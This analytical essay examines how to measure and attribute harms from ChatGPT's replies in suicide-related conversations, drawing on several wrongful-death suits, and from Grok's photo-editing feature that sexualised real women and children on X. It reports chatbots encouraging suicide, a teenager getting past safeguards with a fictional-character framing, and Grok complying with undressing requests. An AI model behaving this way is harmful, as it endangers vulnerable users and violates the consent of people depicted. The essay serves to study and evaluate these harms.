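OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder applied this share to roughly 800 million weekly users and calculated a total of 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, because the conversations are rare and a system that catches enough of them will also raise false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of users actually show these signs in a week, and the system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them by mistake. The weekly share is also a poor guide to the yearly one. If the same people had such conversations every week, the yearly share would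 be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8%.

The US suicide rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Mengesha and colleagues assume that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the US, which would be 144 million of the 800 million. If these people died by suicide at the national rate, the expected number of deaths would be

144,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 20,000 a year

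or nearly 400 a week, without any contribution from ChatGPT. If one in ten of these people had mentioned their thoughts to the chatbot, about 2,000 a year would leave behind a conversation about suicide.

The calculation has several limits:

- Some people have more than one account, and more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week.
- Users are probably younger than the population as a whole, and suicide rates differ by age and sex.
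- People in distress may be more likely than others to turn to a chatbot, or less likely.
- The national rate already includes any deaths that chatbots have caused and leaves out any they have prevented.
- The calculation assumes that ChatGPT has no effect, so it cannot be evidence that it has none.

Growth in use also raises this background number. According to Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. If the US share of users stayed constant, the expected number of suicides among US users would have risen from about 3,500 a year to about 21,000. A rise in deaths among users is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT has become more dangerous.

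National statistics would not show a modest effect either. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, the national total of nearly 50,000 deaths would change by about 200, but it can change by several hundred from year to year by chance.

Because of the background rate, many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT, but this does not explain or excuse what ChatGPT wrote to them. A reply that encourages suicide is a failure however rare such replies are, just as a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus has broken the rule. Judging whether these failures are becoming more common, though, requires knowing their rate per conversation.

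### A framework for measuring the replies

Mengesha and colleagues counted harmful replies instead of deaths. They used their SORT template (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe) to write a monitoring question: among US chatbot conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, how many per calendar year had a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them?

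As worded, the question counts a bad reply that did no lasting damage and leaves out a death that followed only good replies. A narrower question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would be closer to what worries most people. But the researchers note that very few incidents would fit it fully, while many, such as similar deaths of adults, would fit it in part.

The analysts then sort the evidence on harm and exposure into four tiers. In the first, an authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as a crash register does. In the second, the analysts combine partial sources. In the third, experts estimate a plausible range. In the fourth, the analysts abstain because the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines the confidence in the result. The chatbot study uses second-tier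 evidence for both and reports medium confidence.

The two trends together place a harm on one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation of causes, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for the people still exposed |
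| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Possibly nothing further |

The term "mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should, because total harm can grow for years on this trajectory, as it did in the researchers' chatbot estimate.

### Reworking the estimate for 2024 and 2025

In 2024 there were an estimated 2.4 million harmful replies in 4 million relevant conversations, a rate of 0.60. In 2025 there were an estimated 4 million in 12 million, a rate of 0.33, so the rate fell to 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.56 of its earlier value. The paper inverts the fraction, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55, but this does not affect the conclusion. Harmful replies grew by a factor of 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so the correct fraction is 1.7/3, or about 0.57 with these rounded figures.

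To account for uncertainty, the researchers assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within those margins and classified each draw. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat, but that rule alone does not seem to explain the 31.6%. It gives about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable when applied to the stated margins, so the published classifier presumably uses some further rule or input. In both sets of results, mitigating is about six times as likely as escalating.

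The classifier also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. They calculated exposure, the number of conversations, by multiplying the estimated number of US chatbot users by OpenAI's 0.15%, so its tripling reflects only the estimated growth in users. If the true share of users having such conversations in 2024 was half of what OpenAI measured in late 2025, exposure grew sixfold. They calculated harm, the number of harmful replies, by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of bad replies. Dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users and the 0.15%, leaving only that assumed share.

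The researchers assumed that this share was 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, when they treated GPT-4o as the default model, 20% in August and September with the first GPT-5, and 8% from October with an updated GPT-5. The figures come from OpenAI, and the researchers note that it reported some results only as graphs or relative changes and published nothing for models before GPT-4o. The figure for early 2024 is therefore not based on data for the models in use then.

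OpenAI also says that the error rates in its tests do not represent ordinary use, because it chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The trend would still hold if the tests exaggerated the failure rate equally for every model, but a new model's improvement on difficult test cases may be larger or smaller than its improvement on ordinary conversations.

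OpenAI estimated that, in real conversations about self-harm and suicide, replies that fell short of its standards became about 65% less common as it introduced the updated GPT-5 and other safeguards. This is close to the 60% reduction the researchers assumed for that update, from 20% to 8%. OpenAI gave no such figure for the larger change from GPT-4o to the first GPT-5, which accounts for most of the assumed improvement.

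Its other results suggest that this step may have been much smaller. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, mental health experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the updated model failed in 8% of conversations, GPT-4o would have failed in about 17%, far below 60%. Assuming that use grew steadily through 2025, the rate of harm that year would have been about 0.85 times the 2024 rate, and the number of harmful replies would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 1.7.

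This alternative also has a weakness, because it implies that the first GPT-5 was slightly worse than GPT-4o. The experts and the automated graders used different test conversations, so their results may not be comparable. The experts agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. With the researchers' later figures of 20% and 8%, the rate of harm falls as long as GPT-4o's true failure rate was above about 12%. The finding that the rate fell is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

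The yearly totals also don't show the changes within 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, and if use grew steadily, harmful replies rose from about 280,000 in January to about 640,000 in July, then fell to about 130,000 in December. Until August, the rate stayed at 60%, so growth in use was increasing the harm. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and reversal like this within a period. They also assume that everyone used the default model, although some people chose others. If the most attached users stayed with GPT-4o, the people at greatest risk may have benefited least from the new model.

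### Why the database count jumped

Mengesha and colleagues also used two public databases to find a minimum number of harmful conversations. In the AI Incident Database, they counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The increase came almost entirely from two 2025 entries that each described many cases. One was an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote harms including suicide. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

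OpenAI's published statistic therefore added to the apparent rise in harm. The statistic was about users' distress, and many of those users may have received good replies, so the entry does not properly fit the monitoring question. Without the entries that covered many people, the 2025 matches were six individual cases and three reports of safety tests, while both 2024 matches were individual suicides.

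Counts in the OECD's incident monitor were similarly inflated, though on a smaller scale. Full matches rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that an editor of the AI Incident Database attributes part of the overall rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny.

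### General and specific causation

In cases about drugs and chemicals, lawyers often distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm to a particular person. A drug can cause heart attacks even if one patient who took it had a heart attack for another reason.

OpenAI's tests provide some evidence on the first question, because they show that its models sometimes give replies that clinicians consider unsafe. To establish general causation, researchers would also have to show that such replies make suicide more likely. OpenAI's figures cover only the conversations, not what happened to the people afterwards.

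Simply comparing death rates would exaggerate the effect, because people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at much higher risk than other users. A fair comparison needs two groups with the same earlier risk, of which only one received the harmful replies. Suppose the exposed group then had 30 deaths and an equally large unexposed group had 20. The relative risk would be 1.5, and the excess would be

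(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

of the deaths in the exposed group. Even this would not identify which 10 of the 30 people would otherwise have lived. The replies might also have brought forward some deaths that would have happened later in the year, and these would not appear in the excess.

Evidence about an individual can raise or lower the probability that ChatGPT contributed to their death. A contribution is more likely if the person decided against suicide during a conversation, then reversed that decision after a harmful reply. If the person had decided on suicide before opening ChatGPT, its replies are less likely to have caused the death, though a better response might still have prevented it.

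### The timing argument in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, as Orlins summarises it in *Objection*, is partly about the timing of a rule change. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and removed self-harm from the list of content the chatbot was not allowed to engage with. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold.

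If his use grew about tenfold, the number of chats about self-harm grew about a hundredfold. Heavier use alone would account for a factor of 10. The other factor of 10 reflects a change in what the conversations were about. A relaxed rule could explain that change if ChatGPT began to continue conversations that it would previously have cut short.

A decline in Adam's mental health for other reasons could also explain it. A teenager who is becoming more desperate may talk to a chatbot more often and talk more about self-harm. This again raises Hill's question of which is the cause and which is the effect. Both could be true, because harmful replies could have worsened his condition, and his worsening condition could have led him to seek more of them.

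Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam began discussing suicidal thoughts with the chatbot soon after he started using it in September 2024. If that is right, the February revision did not start those conversations, though it may have changed how ChatGPT responded to them. The date the replies changed matters more than the date OpenAI published the new rules, because a rule affects users only when OpenAI trains or instructs a model to follow it, which might happen before or after publication. The flattering GPT-4o update cannot have been a cause, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after Adam died.

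The complaint also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions may have been in referrals to crisis lines, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. To interpret the total, readers would need to know how many replies discouraged suicide, how many encouraged it and how many did neither.

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. These flags are better evidence of a missed opportunity to intervene than of what caused his distress. Because the software had detected the danger, investigators can ask what would probably have happened if it had ended the conversation or alerted an adult.

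### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and attributes it at least partly to his misuse of the product. According to Orlins, the company says he was under 18, lacked parental consent and got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was "building a character" for a story. Thubron adds that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and had sought help from people who ignored him. OpenAI also says Adam reported taking more of a medication that he said made his depression worse.

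He had suicidal thoughts earlier, so ChatGPT probably did not create them. This history does not show whether ChatGPT made him more likely to act on them. It is also weak evidence against the claim that OpenAI should have intervened, since an intervention could matter most for someone already at high risk.

The medication is a stronger rival explanation because it was also a change that can be dated. If the dose went up in February and Adam's messages became darker before ChatGPT's replies changed, that would support OpenAI's account, but if the replies changed first, that would support his parents' account.

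ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than 100 times, so one safeguard was working at least some of the time. But because ChatGPT had repeatedly treated him as someone in danger, the claim that he was asking about a fictional character is a weaker excuse for any later reply. Whether the safeguard was defective depends partly on how easily that claim bypassed it, since a safeguard that many teenagers could bypass with one sentence would be less safe than it should be.

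Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the records.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's safeguards | Replies to similar messages became less safe around February, for other users as well |
| Adam's condition worsened for other reasons | His messages became darker before the replies changed, and people around him saw signs too |
| Safeguards weakened in long conversations | Bad replies cluster late in long conversations, both before and after February |
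| Harmful replies and his condition reinforced each other | Bad replies precede heavier use and darker messages, which precede more bad replies |

The third explanation would be that growing use exposed a latent defect, even if OpenAI's February revision changed nothing. OpenAI has treated reliability in long conversations as a separate problem, and said in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. A heavy user can still encounter a failure at that rate. If each of 20 conversations has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the risk in an average long conversation should be lower.

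The public cannot check these patterns. Adam's parents quoted parts of the logs, and OpenAI says those parts need more context, which it has given the court under seal. Both sides had reason to choose passages that helped them.

### Other suits and the rulings so far

The reported rulings in these suits are about where and how the cases will proceed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination are about deaths, and that the people who died were aged 16 to 48. Coordination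 lets the court handle common questions together, but it does not mean that ChatGPT caused any of the harms or that one answer will fit every case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who were still learning on 1 December 2026 whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 shows why the causal questions must stay separate. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit. He reasoned that whether the model caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused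 the son's.

The same conversations could have contributed to one death and not the other. Delusions about his mother might explain why Soelberg attacked her, while the killing itself might have led to his suicide. According to Daily Journal (2026), a federal court may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Judge Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that the claims were not similar enough. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. The family's complaint mentions Soelberg's divorce and his struggle with alcohol, which would have to be weighed at trial along with the chatbot's role.

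In another suit, Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and his suicide at 23 after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The upgrade reached so many people that some would have become ill and died afterwards even if it had been harmless, so the order of events in one person's life is weak evidence that it caused harm. If Shamblin also talked to an earlier model about similar subjects, comparing its replies with GPT-4o's would be more informative.

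The newest case in San Francisco has a better baseline of earlier use. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his parents, he used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. The family alleges that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. On 30 March he asked it about ending his life, and he died on 22 April. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness and that police named his prolonged philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor.

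If this account is accurate, Mathias had no earlier history of suicidal thoughts, which was the most obvious rival explanation in Raine. But in the family's account, the change began with a new interest of his rather than with an update, and that interest could itself have been an early sign of distress. The full conversations would show who introduced the darker subjects. KQED reports his father's statement that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, which shows how dominant the theme was but not whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept raising it.

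OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In the Habib case, unless Mathias was using GPT-4o some other way, a later model wrote the replies in the last two months of his life, so GPT-4o's particular faults cannot explain them. Thubron reports that after the Raine suit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. Mathias's family says that ChatGPT had information that he was 15. If the ban was still in force and the alleged conversations took place, ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI intended, whatever caused his death.

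The number of suits is a poor measure of whether these harms are becoming more common. Lawyers often prepare cases as a group, so filing dates can cluster even when the harms were spread over many months. Seven families sued in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, announced their suit together with two others. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, but they had coordinated the suits and shared the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Publicity also leads more families to examine a relative's conversations.

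### Logs and comparisons that could decide the question

To examine an individual death, investigators need every message in order, with the model version, system prompt and safety flags for each reply. The model name shown in the app is not enough, because in 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Someone who had selected GPT-4o may therefore have received replies from a different model. Medical records, messages to friends and relatives' accounts would help to date any decline that began outside ChatGPT.

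A different case shows why excerpts from chat logs are insufficient. OpenAI faces 41 suits over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). OpenAI says that the attacker's use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This weakens a claim that growing use led to the attack or that the messages identified the target, but it does not show what the messages did contain. OpenAI has asked the court to keep the whole history sealed. British Columbia's government and the school district object that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and they want only the sensitive parts blacked out. On 17 December 2026, the court will hear a request from the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* to open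 the records.

To test the timing argument in Raine, OpenAI could run all of Adam's messages, from before and after February 2025, many times through the models it used in each period. If the later model gave less safe replies to the same messages, the change in his conversations could not be due only to his decline. If the models gave similar replies, the February revision would be an unlikely cause, though both models' replies might still have been unsafe. OpenAI should keep the earlier conversation fixed in each run, because a different reply in January might have led Adam to write something different in March.

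Data from other users would provide a second test. The February revision applied to everyone, so OpenAI could compare replies to similar messages across thousands of conversations in the weeks before and after it. For the later restrictions on conversations with minors, OpenAI could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18. These users are much alike, so a sudden difference in harmful replies at the age limit would be good evidence that the restrictions worked. The comparison would be less clear if many minors gave a false age.

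The removal of GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 is a partial withdrawal test. OpenAI could compare harmful replies before and after that date among people who had still been using the model, and use other customers to adjust for changes that affected everyone. But losing a chatbot they had become attached to might itself distress some people. And if OpenAI was already sending most of the sensitive conversations to safer models, removing GPT-4o might make little difference even if its own replies had been dangerous.

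All these comparisons measure replies, which are common enough to study. Finding an effect on deaths would be much harder. Suppose OpenAI introduced a new safeguard in stages and followed 200,000 people whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal intent, half of whom received the safeguard a year before the rest. If 0.5% of such people would normally die by suicide within a year, about 500 people would die in the group without the safeguard and, if it prevented one death in ten, about 450 in the other. The study would have little more than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. OpenAI would also first need permission to link its accounts to death records.

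## Grok's image editing: harm that came with a new function

The sexualised pictures that spread on X at the turn of 2026 were public, unlike ChatGPT's private conversations, and several groups counted them. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own account on X, the social network that xAI then owned. When users tag the account in a post, it publicly replies with text or a picture.

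On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to The Independent. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) describes an editing button that appeared on images in people's posts. Users had Grok remove the clothes of women and children in real photographs, or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

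| Period | What X or Musk did | Images that Grok posted on X |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 30 December | X adds the feature on 29 December | 311,762 in nine days |
| 31 December to 8 January | Musk shares his bikini picture on 31 December | More than 4.4 million in nine days |
| From 8 or 9 January | X limits image creation to paying users | Significantly fewer |
| 13 to 14 January | X announces on 14 January that it is blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Under 10% show people in minimal attire, down from about half |

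Conger and colleagues took their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The percentages in the last row come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

### How many of the images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 (0.5% of the sample) that likely showed children, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, these rates give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that likely showed children.

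Sampling error is small for the larger figure, at about 30,000 either way with 95% confidence. The range for the images of children is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Center used AI to help sort the images, although a spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the sample was "manually reviewed". Images of children were rare enough in the sample that even a small error rate matters. If the software had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other images, it would have added about 20 to the 101 unless reviewers caught them.

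The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition ignores consent, so the 3 million is not a count of victims. It would include Musk's picture of himself and pictures that adult performers requested of themselves as marketing. KEYT reports that the performers' requests may have started the trend.

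Two other counts are similar in scale. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, which is close to the Center's figure for women of almost 2 million. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, somewhat below the average of 200,000 implied by Conger and colleagues' estimate.

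The figure for children is less secure. For *Grok Unleashed*, the data report behind the AI Forensics brief, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to estimate the ages of people in 20,000 images. The model estimated that about 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or under, and a manual check of that 2% found 30 images of young-looking girls and women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's share, and would imply about 7,000 images instead of 23,000. But the manual check could not find children the model had misclassified as adults, and the sample began four days earlier than the Center's.

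Bouchaud's data also give a rough idea of how often people edited strangers' photos. At least a quarter of 50,000 posts that tagged Grok asked for an image. Only about 7% of the posts were new posts or replies by the person who had started the thread. Even if all of those asked for an image, at least 70% of the image requests were replies to somebody else's post. Some of the original posters may have invited the edits or posted a photo of another person, but most requesters were not editing pictures they had posted themselves.

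### Why the timing is strong evidence

Grok posted 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. If surges this large start on X once a year for unrelated reasons, the chance of one starting between 29 and 31 December would be 3/365, or 0.8%. If a launch like this one has a one-in-four chance of starting a surge, the odds would be about 30 to 1 in favour of the launch as the cause.

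Most of the other usual explanations also don't fit. Publicity did not inflate the counts, because researchers based them on Grok's posts, not on complaints. X's audience cannot have grown fourteenfold in a week. X's head of product reported record engagement in early January, but the image craze may have contributed to that. Grok could not have posted any of these pictures without the ability to edit photos, so the episode is a clear case of capability expansion.

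It is harder to say how rare sexualised images were beforehand. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January, but if it sampled in proportion to the number of posts, most of those images may date from the last two days. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the 1.8 million sexualised images that followed would be nearly six times as many, so that is the minimum increase.

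Harm per image is a poor measure here because the new function itself multiplied the number of images. If the earlier share was about half, the rate per image hardly changed, and an engineer who used it would attribute the whole rise to increased use. The rate per user of X rose at least several times over.

### The button or the publicity

Grok was already producing sexualised images of people before the image-editing button launched. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. AI Forensics says that users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in the months before the launch, and that requests escalated throughout December. According to its timeline, on 28 December, the day before the feature arrived, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised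 images of two young girls. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that the problem of non-consensual AI images on the platform goes much further than Grok.

The button may still have caused the surge. Booth attributes the rampant use of Grok for such images to a late December update. But the surge followed Musk's posts more closely than it followed the launch, and Grok's account posted the 4.4 million images, which people could already get by tagging it. The odds of 30 to 1 therefore favour the launch and the publicity together, but don't show how much each contributed. X could work that out if its logs record whether each request came through the button or a tag. If most came through tags, a trend that Musk promoted, using an existing function, would explain more of the rise than the new button would.

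### What the restrictions achieved

X first responded by hiding the media tab on Grok's profile on 1 January, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all* (2026). This made the pictures harder to browse but did not prevent new ones.

The restriction to paying users had a larger effect. AI Forensics found that verified users, who can buy that status from X, made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the volume would have fallen by 78%. Some people probably did subscribe. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the restriction raised X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases by 18% in one day, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

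A paywall changes who can make images but not necessarily what they ask for, so the fall in the share of images showing minimal attire to under 10% needs another explanation. AI Forensics infers that X had added safeguards, which fits the announcement of 14 January. Paying users may also have wanted different pictures, or become more careful once governments were investigating. X could test whether safeguards caused the fall by running saved requests from December through the January system. If both reductions are accurate, about 4% of the earlier number of minimal-attire images remained on X (0.22 × 0.19), a fall of roughly 96%.

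Overall harm probably fell by less. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people can make sexual images in private and outsiders cannot count them. Limits on new images also left old ones in place. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported the Center's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

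### Four accounts of the same surge

The timing shows that a change in late December multiplied the harm, but not what kind of failure this was or whether the system failed at all.

| Account | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A safeguard was missing | xAI meant Grok to refuse these requests, and adding a filter stops most of the images |
| The function worked as designed | Launch documents or test results show that xAI expected such images and chose to allow them |
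| Users misused it | People had to trick the system, or a small group made most of the images |
| Demand moved from other tools | Use of other undressing tools fell by about as much as use of Grok rose |

Grok's account posted on 2 January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Faces Criticism*, 2026). This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can write a plausible apology without any information about its own engineering. KnowTechie reports better evidence from an xAI technical employee, who acknowledged the problem and said that the team was tightening the guardrails. The fall in mid-January also suggests that a filter was possible and effective.

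AI Forensics argues instead that "the system worked as intended", since users needed only simple requests. But simple requests would also have worked if xAI had intended to build a filter and failed. Evidence of xAI's intentions would settle the matter. Virginia alleges in its complaint that Musk personally pressed staff in 2025 to loosen restrictions on Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, and that the company rolled out a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. That mode appeared on Grok's website in August, so it is better evidence of xAI's attitude to adult content than of how the feature on X was designed. Both accounts could be right about different images, since xAI may have wanted Grok to put adults in bikinis and failed to stop it from doing the same to children.

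Misuse by a small group seems unlikely to explain the incident. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, or fewer than three each on average, although a partial sample would miss much of what the heaviest users made. Some people did evade the safeguards, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a report on a Telegram channel devoted to it, but most users had no need to. Deliberate requests and the missing filter can both be to blame, since an effective filter would have blocked most of the images users requested.

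The known demand elsewhere was far too small for people switching to Grok to explain the surge. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied about 17,000 requests for AI nudes on the message board 4chan, of which 12,615, or about three quarters, targeted people who were not celebrities. The total is less than a tenth of the number of sexualised images of women that Grok made on an average day. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Traffic to commercial undressing apps would be a better test.

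Displacement, the movement of users to other sites or tools, matters more for judging the restrictions. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a 4chan board after the passage of the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images. The board received on average about 3,300 more posts than its synthetic control, a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the law, and 86% of sampled posts were requests for such images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of image-making tools on 4chan briefly rose in July and August 2025, after the model-sharing site Civitai removed models of real people in May. Some of the people X shut out in January probably went to Grok's app or to other tools.

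### What xAI and the authorities say

Musk has put the responsibility on users. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026) quotes him as saying on 14 January that Grok makes images only on request and refuses anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" produces something unexpected, xAI fixes the bug immediately. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. This doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, which also covers images of children in swimwear and underwear.

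Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the questions it is examining, including whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service. The answer could establish a breach of duty without showing which of the four accounts is right, because X could have skipped the assessment whatever went wrong afterwards. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and in February and March it planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October, setting aside the duties specific to children. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography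 on X, but X had fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The part about illegal content remained open, with no provisional finding against X.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it submitted a special risk report before deploying them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. On 3 December 2026, as a new EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect, she described the investigation as still undecided. She writes that xAI's guardrails "were removed,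 or never built". This affects attribution, because removing guardrails would have created a new defect with a date, while never building them would have left a latent defect that the surge exposed.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI and Grok on 14 January. Virginia and Oregon each filed suit on 23 November. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) lists SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, among the defendants, and FOX 5 DC lists xAI as a SpaceX subsidiary. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading consumers by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The states' allegations about Musk and his staff are still unproven.

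### Whether a function that works as designed can be defective

Even if xAI's records show no mistake and Grok did exactly what its designers wanted, it could still be defective in the sense of being less safe than it should be. AI Forensics calls the episode foreseeable misuse, and the reports from May and the requests in December support that description. If a filter can also stop most of the harm within days without hindering legitimate users much, then releasing the function without one was bad design.

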